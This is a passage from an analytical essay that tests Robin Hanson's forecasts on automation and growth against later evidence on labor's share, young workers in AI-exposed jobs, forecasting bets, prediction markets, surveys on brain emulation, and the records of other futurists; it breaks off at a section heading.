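### Did wages track output per head?

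American output per head rose by about half between 1998 and 2026, more than three times as much as the median wage. Part of this gap comes from the choice of price index. Hanson's model measures wages in units of output, but the usual wage figures are adjusted for consumer prices, which have risen about 0.3 percentage points a year faster than the prices of everything the country produces. Adjusted for output prices instead, the median wage rose by about a quarter. Another part of the gap comes from inequality, which the model leaves out because all of its workers are alike.

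The labor share avoids both problems. In the model, workers together receive a constant fraction of output until machines start taking jobs. If the measured share falls, average pay is lagging behind output.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' labor share for businesses outside farming fell from about 63% in 2000 to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The previous low was 52.8%, set one quarter earlier, according to the bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. If workers still received 63% of the same output, their average hourly pay would be about 20% higher.

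A second official measure covers the whole economy and counts only employees' pay and benefits. By that measure, workers received 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year 2026 is on course to be the first since 1929 in which they receive less than half. This share isn't comparable with the bureau's, because the bureau adds an estimate for the work of self-employed people and leaves out government and owner-occupied housing.

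The early-phase prediction was therefore right about the direction of wages and wrong about their speed. In Hanson's second version of the model, machines take over one job type at a time. This allows for a lag, because the human share of income is proportional to 1 − x, the fraction of job types that people still do. A fall in that share from 63% to 52.7% would mean that machines had taken over about 16% of the job types people did in 2000. But this reconciles the model with the data only if automation caused the whole decline, and few economists think it did.

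### Why labor's share fell

Some of the decline may come from accounting. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) attributes about a third of the fall up to then to the way statisticians estimate the labor income of the self-employed. *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng, 2020) argues that the accounting treatment of software, research and similar products explains the entire decline.

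To illustrate their argument, suppose a firm has an income of 100 and pays 60 in wages, 10 of it to programmers who write software for the firm's own use. Labor's share is 60%. If statisticians count the software as an investment, they add its value of 10 to the firm's output and to its owners' income. Wages are still 60, but income is now 110, so labor's share falls to 54.5%. American statisticians made this change for software in 1999 and for research in 2013, and revised the earlier figures to match. The change makes sense because software lasts for years, but it means that a firm that hires more programmers can lower the measured labor share without replacing anyone.

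Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, found that the long rise in capital's share of income after depreciation came almost entirely from housing. Housing affects the whole-economy figure of 49.6%, which includes the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, but it can't explain much of the fall in the bureau's figure, which excludes that rent.

Trade is a more likely explanation for the fall in labor's share in the early 2000s. Elsby and colleagues found that the share fell most in the industries most exposed to imports, and suggested that firms had moved the most labor-intensive parts of their production abroad. The production that stays in the country needs more capital, so labor's share falls even though machines haven't replaced any workers.

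Other economists blame market power, because a firm that can charge well above its costs pays out a smaller part of its income in wages. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power*, estimated that the average American firm's markup over marginal cost rose from 21% in 1980 to 61%. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, found that labor's share had fallen mainly because sales moved to large, profitable firms where it was already low, while it had changed much less in the typical firm. This finding fits poorly with a simple account of automation, in which firms throughout an industry would buy machines and cut their wage bills.

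Whether cheaper machines lower labor's share depends on the elasticity of substitution, the same quantity that separates Hanson's formula from the weak-link models. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, estimated an elasticity between capital and labor of about 1.25 and concluded that falling equipment prices explained about half of the worldwide decline in labor's share. If the elasticity is below 1, as many other estimates suggest, cheaper equipment raises labor's share instead. Machines can still lower it by taking over workers' tasks, which is different from adding equipment to the same tasks.

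AI can't have caused most of the fall in labor's share, because the bureau's measure had already dropped to about 57% by 2016, six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The latest decline is harder to judge. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, labor costs per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations fell 0.8%, while profits per unit rose 18.7%. Automation could produce that pattern, but so could pricing power or an ordinary boom in profits.

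### Displacement and new kinds of work

To isolate the effect of machines, economists compare places or groups of workers that faced different amounts of automation. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared 722 local labor markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. It calculated each area's exposure from its mix of industries and the spread of industrial robots through those industries in Europe, so that conditions in American firms would not distort the result. After adjusting for trade between areas, it found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. American firms added about one robot per thousand workers in those years, so the national effect was small, but it was large in places that made cars.

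A later paper, *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), found a much larger effect on the wage gap between workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the workforce into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and birthplace. Between 1980 and 2016, groups that had specialized in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries saw their wages fall relative to other groups, and this accounts for 50% to 70% of the change in relative wages. Men without a high school diploma earned about 15% less in real terms in 2016 than in 1980. Automation can evidently lower some people's wages for decades while the average rises. Hanson's model excludes this possibility because it treats workers as interchangeable.

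The same two economists have also estimated how well new tasks made up for lost ones, which is the main thing Hanson left out. Their *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) gives these yearly effects on the demand for American labor:

| Period | Tasks lost to machines | New tasks for people | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | −0.48% | +0.47% | −0.01% |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70% | +0.35% | −0.35% |

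For forty years the two almost canceled out. In Hanson's terms, 1 − x stayed constant even though machines kept taking over jobs. After 1987 it shrank by 0.35% a year, or about 10% over the next thirty years. These estimates are indirect, because the method infers lost tasks from falls in an industry's labor share that prices and its mix of inputs don't explain. If firms in the industry gained pricing power, the method would count some of the resulting fall in labor share as automation.

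Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured new work more directly in *New Frontiers*. Using the Census Bureau's lists of job titles, which are updated every decade, they found that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that had not existed in 1940. They also matched patents to occupations by comparing their texts. Inventions that improved what an occupation produces led to new titles and more demand for workers, while inventions that automated its tasks did the opposite. Automation's negative effect on demand for workers has grown since 1980, without a matching increase in the positive effect of inventions that improve what occupations produce.

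Hanson's omission was therefore serious for the twentieth century but less so for the years since he wrote. New tasks still appear, but they no longer replace all the tasks lost to automation. Before 1980, much new work was in mid-wage factory and office jobs. Since then, it has been mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services.

### Young workers in jobs that AI can do

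Evidence on language models is much more recent. The most discussed study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for roughly one in six American workers. It followed millions of employees month by month and ranked their occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could speed up. Software development and customer service rank high, and nursing assistance ranks low.

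Between late 2022 and September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 6% in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same occupations rose 6% to 9%. To cancel out anything that affected a whole firm equally, the economists compared young workers in exposed and less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs still fell 16% relative to the less exposed ones. The economists also separated occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps, using records of what people ask Anthropic's language model, Claude, to do. Young workers lost jobs only in the first group, which fits the distinction between substitutes and complements.

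*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an update with data to June 2026, puts the gap at 19%, up from 15% a year earlier by the same measure. Employment of young workers fell about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the less exposed ones, a relative decline of 19% (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them. There is no such gap for experienced workers, whose numbers have grown in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. Young workers lost most in occupations that depend on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, which language models also learn from.

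Base pay has hardly changed in these records, but firms have stopped recruiting. In Hanson's model, only wages adjust and everyone keeps working. Employers normally dislike cutting the pay of people they already employ, so a stable wage is weaker evidence against displacement than it seems.

### Interest rates, timing and hiring after the pandemic

The best-argued alternative comes from *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), by two economists at Google. They examined 238 million American job postings and found that postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, over six months before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March. Nearly half of the fall in employment that the payroll study showed for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before businesses could buy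 a corporate version of ChatGPT. Firms are unlikely to have reorganized their work around a new and unreliable chatbot in six months.

They also explain why a general hiring freeze would look like a problem specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody joins or leaves for a year. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Every older group stays the same size, because younger colleagues age into it. In the postings data, openings for junior and senior staff in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, which fits a general freeze better than machines replacing beginners.

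Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, concede part of this. When they compare workers within the same firm, the decline becomes noticeable only in 2024, so other causes explain at least some of the earlier decline. But they reject the argument about interest rates. The Google economists cite research by Zens, Böck and Zörner to argue that easily automated jobs suffer most when rates rise. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors obtained that study's underlying data and found that jobs exposed to language models are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. The data are coarse and don't separate workers by age, so this finding weakens the interest-rate argument but doesn't refute it.

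Later data have strengthened the payroll study. The gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, whereas a one-off hiring freeze should stop shrinking the youngest group once hiring recovers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report that exposed young workers had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall did more than undo a hiring boom. Remote work doesn't seem to explain the fall either. However, the gap shrinks when they account for education, was partly visible before language models came into wide use, and is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. With improved data, the comparison within firms has also become more sensitive to how they set it up. They rightly describe their results as patterns, not estimates of what AI caused. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs since 2024,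 but nobody can yet say by how much.

### Studies that find little effect

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 to identify which workers and employers used AI. The survey covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, and they linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after chatbots appeared. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the average effect on earnings and on hours was close to zero, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. The same was true of workers who used chatbots daily.

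Young Danes had also lost ground in exposed occupations, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the American decline. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because the records stop in December 2024 and cover chatbots rather than systems that can carry out long tasks alone. The American gap first becomes noticeable within firms only in 2024. Comparing workplaces also can't detect harm that spreads to both kinds of workplace. If cheap machine translation lowers the going rate for translators, those who avoid the software are paid less too.

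The study found plenty of change within jobs. About 17% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of AI where employers promoted it, and about 8% where they did not. These tasks included checking AI output and writing rules for AI use. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other work. An earlier version, *Large Language Models* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), put the average saving at only 3% of working time, leaving little to turn into higher pay or fewer jobs. Hanson's fixed list of jobs leaves out this sort of new work, though Korinek and Suh might object that checking a draft is an old task.

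National surveys also show little disruption. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied June, July and August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work and businesses were using AI widely. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, older graduates, or young people without degrees. Including people who had stopped searching but still wanted a job raised the rate by nearly two points but did not change the conclusion. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI, but it did find tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young ones. According to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the first report from Yale's Budget Lab found that the shares of Americans in jobs with high, medium and low exposure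 had stayed steady since ChatGPT's release. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab still saw no clear effect in October 2026.

These findings can all be true together. A graduate who can't get a software job and takes one in a hospital instead lowers employment in an exposed occupation, raises it in another, and is never counted as unemployed. The graduate may earn a lower salary and have little use for their degree, which unemployment figures would not show.

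### Missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labor research group, and the organization RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, which estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. That trend leads to about 33.4 million jobs, compared with the actual 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The report concludes that the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, which agrees with the payroll data.

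Only part of the gap consists of jobs that once existed. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The remaining 800,000 in the gap are jobs that would have appeared if the old trend had continued. That trend is a guess, because it starts before one recession and ends at the top of a long expansion, and different years would give a different number. The report lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes alongside AI. Starting the count in April 2023, close to the end of that boom, also makes the decline look larger.

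The decline of 700,000 is still unusual in a growing economy. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings also fell. In the year to June 2026 it was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while in the broader economy it barely changed.

None of this has led to mass dismissals. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman Sachs expects firms to keep hiring and firing very little for another year. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, attributes young workers' troubles to the same sluggish market rather than to AI, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson responds in the same article that "whatever it is," the effect is "not going away".

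### Programmers and janitors

Hanson wrote in a 1994 footnote that janitors' jobs should be safe for longer than programmers' jobs, a claim that can now be checked against employment figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Outlook Handbook* gives the following figures for 2024 and projections for the next ten years.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2024 | Median yearly pay | Projected change by 2034 |
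|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 121,000 | $98,670 | −6% |
| Software developers and testers | 1.9 million | $131,450 | +15% |
| Janitors and building cleaners | 2.4 million | $35,930 | +2% |

The number of programmers has fallen by four-fifths since 1998, when the handbook counted about 648,000. This is only weak support for the footnote, because most of the fall came before language models could write useful code. Employers moved routine coding abroad and gave the title "developer" to people who design software as well as write it. Most readers in 1994 would have called these developers programmers, and there are far more of them now than there were then. Software jobs have also paid much more than janitorial work over the past three decades, so the footnote would have been poor career advice.

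Postings for entry-level software developers fell 27% in four years while pay for senior developers jumped, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do*. Postings peaked in 2022, so measuring from that year exaggerates the decline. The rise in senior pay is harder to explain with interest rates. Autor and Thompson have argued that when machines take the simpler tasks in an occupation, the remaining work requires more expertise, so employment can fall while wages rise. By that argument, AI would substitute for junior programmers while complementing senior ones.

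The footnote deserves partial credit on employment. Young programmers have lost jobs, while nothing similar has happened to janitors. But programmers as a whole haven't become worse off than janitors, and experienced programmers are doing better than ever.

### Comparisons that can't test the model

Even if Hanson's model were exactly right, many of these studies would find no effect on pay. People in the model are interchangeable and can change jobs instantly, so everyone earns the same wage. If AI took over 2% of all job types, wages in the model would fall 2% relative to output per head, for chatbot users and everyone else alike. A study that compares the two groups, as the Danish one does, would correctly find no difference.

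The employment gap among young American workers doesn't test the model's forecast of falling wages either. In the model, people leave the jobs that machines take and crowd into the rest, which roughly matches the 11% fall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations and the 10% rise in the others. But the same movement would occur in an economy where new jobs kept wages rising forever. The two cases differ in what happens to pay once people have few jobs left to move into, and in 2026 employers were still hiring young workers in the less exposed occupations.

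The labor share could in principle show what these comparisons miss, since it covers everyone. But it was falling for other reasons long before AI, and it has moved little so far compared with the drop toward zero that full automation would bring. Both Hanson and his critics expect average wages to rise with output, though more slowly, until machines do a large part of all jobs. Another few years of slow pay growth would therefore not be evidence for either side. Anthropic found that people use AI for only a fraction of the tasks it could already do.

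## Bets, markets, surveys and rival forecasters

Hanson seldom gave probabilities for his forecasts in the 1990s, but he later bet money on some related opinions. The odds a bettor accepts show roughly how confident he is. Someone who risks $1,200 to win $100 can expect to profit only if he thinks his chance of losing is below 1 in 13, or about 7.7%.

### Hanson's wagers

In 2014, commentators warned that software would soon take over many jobs. Hanson responded in *AI Boom Bet Offers* (2014) by offering bets on official American statistics. He has since made at least two more bets about AI.

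| Event Hanson bet on | His side | Odds he gave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US labor share falls below 40% by 2025 | No | 12 to 1 | Won |
| Computer and electronics hardware exceeds 5% of the US economy by 2025 | No | 20 to 1 | Almost certainly won |
| GPT models earn $1 billion from customers before 2025 | No | – | Lost |
| Uploads arrive before other human-level AI | Yes | – | Open |

Chris Hallquist took the labor-share bet, staking $100 against Hanson's $1,200. The share had dropped from 64% to 58% over the previous decade, and Hanson thought causes other than automation might lower it further. He would lose only if it dropped another 18 points, three times as far, in about the same time. On 1 January 2025 Hanson recorded a win and added that Hallquist was "nowhere to be found". In Hanson's own growth model, a fall from 58% to 40% would mean that machines had taken over 31% of the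 job types people still did in 2014, so his win rules out only automation on about that scale.

In support of the hardware bet, Hanson argued that software able to replace workers would sell in huge quantities, and that buyers would need computers to run it. Hardware's share of the economy had fallen from 2.3% in 1997 to 1.56% in 2012. A Twitter user, harryh, staked $50 against Hanson's $1,000, and another user offered the same bet at 30 to 1. Hanson didn't give the final share in his 2025 update, but the share can't have come near 5%. At the end of 2025, buyers worldwide were spending about $240 billion a year on AI chips, equal to 0.8% of the roughly $30 trillion American economy. Adding all of that to the 2012 share still gives less than 2.5%.

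This was a good test, because in Hanson's model computers' share of income rises sharply when machines replace workers. But the series seems to cover production by American manufacturers, so a boom in chips from Taiwan would barely have affected it. Hanson said he would have preferred to bet on software and on world totals if he could have found the data.

He also offered 8 to 1 that computer science and engineering would not exceed 15% of American college majors by 2025 (the figure for 2010 was 7.9%), and 10 to 1 that the number of computer science majors would not rise from 43,000 to more than 200,000. All four thresholds were so far from the values at the time that automation could have sped up a good deal without him losing any of the bets.

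Winning a bet doesn't prove that the winner's reasons were right. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002) describes a wager between the publisher Jason Epstein and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. Epstein expected that by 2010 shops would print most of the world's books on demand. Cerf bet against him because he expected half of all books to be electronic by then. Cerf won the bet, although both forecasts were wrong.

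Hanson's loss is more informative than his wins. *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, describes his bet that OpenAI's GPT line of language models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. By 2024 OpenAI was earning several billion dollars a year. A billion dollars is only about a thousandth of one percent of world product, so the loss has no direct bearing on his growth forecasts, but it does count against his judgment of how soon AI software would be worth paying for. In 1994 he expected uploads to arrive before such software because he thought it would be so hard to write.

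The open bet tests that expectation. Barnett asked Metaculus forecasters whether uploads would come before AI built from scratch in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, and as of late 2024, 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning. Aldred (2024) asked about the reverse order in *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*, and 76 forecasters gave uploading a 1% chance. They evidently doubt that even human-level AI could quickly solve the problems of brain science.

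### The date moved and the condition stayed

The odds Hanson gave on the labor share in 2014 don't fit his median date of 2025 for very fast growth, because in his model such growth pushes the human share of income toward zero. The median implied a 50% chance of such growth by 2025, but some of that chance covered years that had already passed by 2014. If the chance was the same every year from 1998, about 23% remained for the last ten years, and a forecast more concentrated around 2025 would have left more. Hanson's odds made sense only if he put the chance below 7.7%. Either he had dropped the date by then, or he had always regarded it as the output of a curve and not as his own opinion.

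Hanson's later statements put AI much further off. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that he thinks AI is probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. Bergal (2019), who took part in the interview, contrasts this with the 50 years that AI researchers typically gave. In The Blaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson said he was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not arrive within thirty years and that he would be happy to bet on it.

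In the same answer, Hanson repeated the other half of his 1998 argument almost unchanged. He said that once human-level AI is as cheap to rent as a human worker, the world economy could double every few months. A typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. If factories could make everything that factories need, the economy could double about that fast, but factories can't make people, and the human population takes decades to double. So he kept the conditional forecast but gave up the date, at least for AI, and he could still expect fast growth sooner if uploads came first.

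Hanson also looked for signs of faster automation in 1,505 expert reports on 832 types of job between 1999 and 2019, which he describes in his blog post *Automation*. *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) found no change in how much American jobs were being automated, or in which ones. Jobs that became more automated did no better or worse in pay or employment. According to Hanson's post *No Recent Automation Revolution*, 25 mundane features, such as whether equipment sets the pace of work, explain over half of the differences in automation between jobs. Two well-known measures of which jobs computers would soon threaten did not improve the predictions made from those features.

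These results agree with the early phase of his model but are weaker evidence about what comes next. Hanson argued that most revolutions grow out of earlier trends, so a revolution in automation should already have been visible. But in his 2004 essay, the next growth mode arrives with very little warning. If he was right, one would expect the twenty years before it to be quiet. He made the losing bet on GPT models within a year of publishing the study.

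### What uploads cost on a betting market in 2000

Hanson's interest in betting on science led to Idea Futures, a website where people used play money to trade on claims about the future. According to Ars Electronica's *Idea Futures*, Sean Morgan, Mark James and a group of engineers and programmers in Calgary turned his proposal into a working market. The site later became the Foresight Exchange.

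The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, ran a separate real-money market for its senior members. A trader could buy a coupon that paid 100 if a claim came true. The institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists two prices for each claim, the most anyone would pay for a coupon and the least anyone would accept.

| Claim | Price in 2000 | Position in December 2026 |
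|---|---|---|
| The first intelligence in a computer will be an upload | 52–55% | Open, but unlikely |
| Someone makes an upload before 2030 | 20–60% | Open, and almost certain to fail |
| World product doubles between 2025 and 2030 | 25–50% | Needs growth of about 18% a year from 2027 |
| Someone wins the Feynman Grand Prize, for nanotechnology, by 2020 | 65–75% | Nobody won it |

Hanson wrote the claim about world product himself. He thought that a drop in the doubling time from 15 years to five would mark a fundamental change in the economy. The claim's price was 30% to 38% in 1999, so traders took the idea seriously, and by 2000 they were less sure either way.

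A gap of 20% to 60% means that almost nobody was trading. Members added only $1,300 to the market during the whole gathering. When one member became convinced that the Feynman prize would almost certainly be won by 2015, they bought every coupon on offer for less than 90, and others then had to push the price back down. Long bets often tie up money that could earn more elsewhere, so the organizers invested the stakes in a stock-market fund.

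The traders also shared many of Hanson's assumptions, and he was there to help them use the software. Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) told people in one session to assume that human-level AI was likely within 5 to 30 years. The prices are best read as the opinion of a small group of enthusiasts, who were also too optimistic about nanotechnology.

### When neuroscientists expect an upload

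Neuroscientists put uploads much later. In 2024 Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them, 33 of whom had published on how brains store memories. The other 279 had presented work at a conference on computational neuroscience. The survey asked when someone would have emulated at least one worm, one mouse and one human so well that the copy's behavior was indistinguishable from the original's. These are the median answers:

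| Species | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median neuroscientist therefore gives uploads only a 10% chance by 2075. Hanson had expected scientists to know enough about the brain for uploads decades earlier, between 2030 and 2050. The year 2125 is approximate, because respondents had to choose from a list that went from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. Only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the conference group replied, but the invitation didn't mention emulation, so the replies shouldn't overrepresent people who are keen on it.

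Another question is close to whether Hanson's method could ever work. If scientists had a detailed map of one animal's brain, and recordings of brain activity from other members of its species that covered every type of cell, could they build an emulation with the first animal's memories? The median probability was 40%, or 62% if they also had recordings from the first animal. Hanson's comparison with porting software assumes that the map and general knowledge of the cells are enough.

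Respondents gave a median probability of 41% that a well-preserved brain would keep enough information to decode at least some memories, but this represents few of them because their answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Most (70.5%) agreed that memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections, but respondents disagreed about how much molecular detail a copy would need.

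*State of Brain Emulation 2025* gives a more optimistic estimate for small brains than the neuroscientists did, but it estimates what researchers could do with enough money. The neuroscientists predicted what will happen with whatever funding the field gets.

### Economists doubt the conditional claim

Experts mostly disagree with Hanson about when uploads will arrive, while economists disagree with him about how machine labor would affect growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with very accurate records, and the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the public sample had 401 people and the survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

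The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but they expected slow adoption, an aging population and bottlenecks to limit its effect.

Karger and colleagues then asked what would happen if progress were rapid. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as a human. This scenario is close to Hanson's premise. His model predicts growth of 45% a year, while the economists' median forecast was 3.5%. The economists expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Across the expert groups,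 respondents attributed about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

The scenario leaves some tasks to people and describes what AI can do, not how widely firms use it. The weak-link models allow slow growth under those conditions, but Hanson's formula still gives 31% growth when a fifth of labor's role stays with humans. The economists gave the scenario a 14% chance, and their answers about it varied far more than their ordinary forecasts. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about what capable AI would do to the economy, not about how fast AI would improve. The arrival of better AI may therefore resolve less of this disagreement than one might hope.

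Forecasters on Metaculus expect larger changes in employment. Frazier and Turan (2026) discuss Metaculus forecasts that total American employment could fall by 2035 while wages rise. In Hanson's model, wages can rise during automation, but employment cannot fall because everyone keeps working.

### A bet on 15% growth

In August 2026 five people bet on whether the kind of growth Hanson forecast will start soon. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if American output per head, after inflation, rises at least 15% within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on this, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho $200,000. The 4-to-1 odds imply a 20% chance of fast growth.

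Growth of 15% a year doubles output in about five years, so this is nearly the same threshold Hanson chose for the Foresight market. The bettors measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession won't count.

They also agreed to count only humans in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. In Hanson's model, that clause determines who wins the bet. After the switch to machine labor, output per human rises by more than 50% in a year. The number of workers, human and machine, more than doubles in the same year, so output per worker falls by about 29%. If statisticians counted machine workers as people, the fast-growth side would lose even though the growth it predicted had occurred.

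The fast-growth side may think its chance of winning is higher than the 20% implied by the odds. If the economy grows explosively, the winners may already be rich from their other investments, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. A bettor who expected to be twice as rich in that case, and so valued each dollar half as much, would accept 4 to 1 only if they thought the chance was at least 33%. This applies less to MacAskill, whose winnings would go to charity.

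The economics blog post *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but treats the disagreement as genuine. The economist Bryan Caplan has made a longer and more demanding bet that world product will not grow more than 30% in any year before 2043. In late 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave him an 88% chance of winning, according to the page for Barnett's question. The remaining 12% is a small chance, but still a high one for growth that fast, which has never happened.

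### Vinge, Kurzweil and Rifkin

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That 25-year window is still open, and it is easier to hit than Moravec's date of 2017. Unlike Hanson, Vinge didn't tie his forecast to one technology, and AI developers have come much closer to what he described than brain researchers have come to an upload. Human-level AI by 2030 wouldn't quite be enough, since he wrote of minds that surpass ours.

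Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and entrepreneur, made far more predictions than any of them. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years in detail, but its wording is so loose that the choice of judge matters as much as the predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he scored 108 of the book's predictions himself and found 89 of them "entirely correct" by the end of 2009. Outside volunteers judged his predictions for that year about half right. Alex Knapp, who reviewed them for Forbes, thought most were wrong, according to The New Atlantis.

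His predictions for 2019 did worse. When 34 volunteers rated 105 of them, half of the ratings were "false" and another 15% were "weakly false", while "true" and "weakly true" together made up 24%. They unanimously rejected several predictions about virtual reality. The prediction they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue, which a forecast of no change would also have got right. Two failed predictions, that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely, briefly came true in 2020 because of the pandemic.

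Hanson did better than Kurzweil on economics. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 cheaper computing would have kept the economy growing and made prices fall in nearly every industry. World output shrank slightly in 2009, and prices outside computing didn't fall as computer prices did. Hanson's 1998 bottleneck argument explains why.

Kurzweil did better than Hanson on software. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, who had graded some of the predictions, thought Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Hanson also overestimated changes in biology, but he underestimated changes in software. He also did worse than the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in their debate over Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, and notes that Hanson had partly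 conceded by 2011.

Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $10,000 that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. To pass, a computer must convince judges in a typed conversation that it is human. Kapor argued that a machine without a body or human experiences couldn't fool a smart judge. Kurzweil expected engineers to copy the brain's principles of operation and then educate the machine hundreds or thousands of times faster than a child. Machines have since been educated by training on text, but this didn't depend on a detailed understanding of the brain.

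UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that language models already pass as human in five- and 15-minute conversations. The bet requires two-hour interviews, which are much harder. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning on Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

The social critic Jeremy Rifkin argued in *The End of Work* (1995) that computers were leading the world toward an economy with almost no workers. About 125 million Americans had jobs that year, and more than 160 million did in 2025. Rifkin was right to worry about who would receive the gains, since labor's share of income has fallen, but for three decades he was wrong about the number of jobs. Hanson's model avoids this error only because it does not include unemployment.

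### How accurate such forecasts usually are

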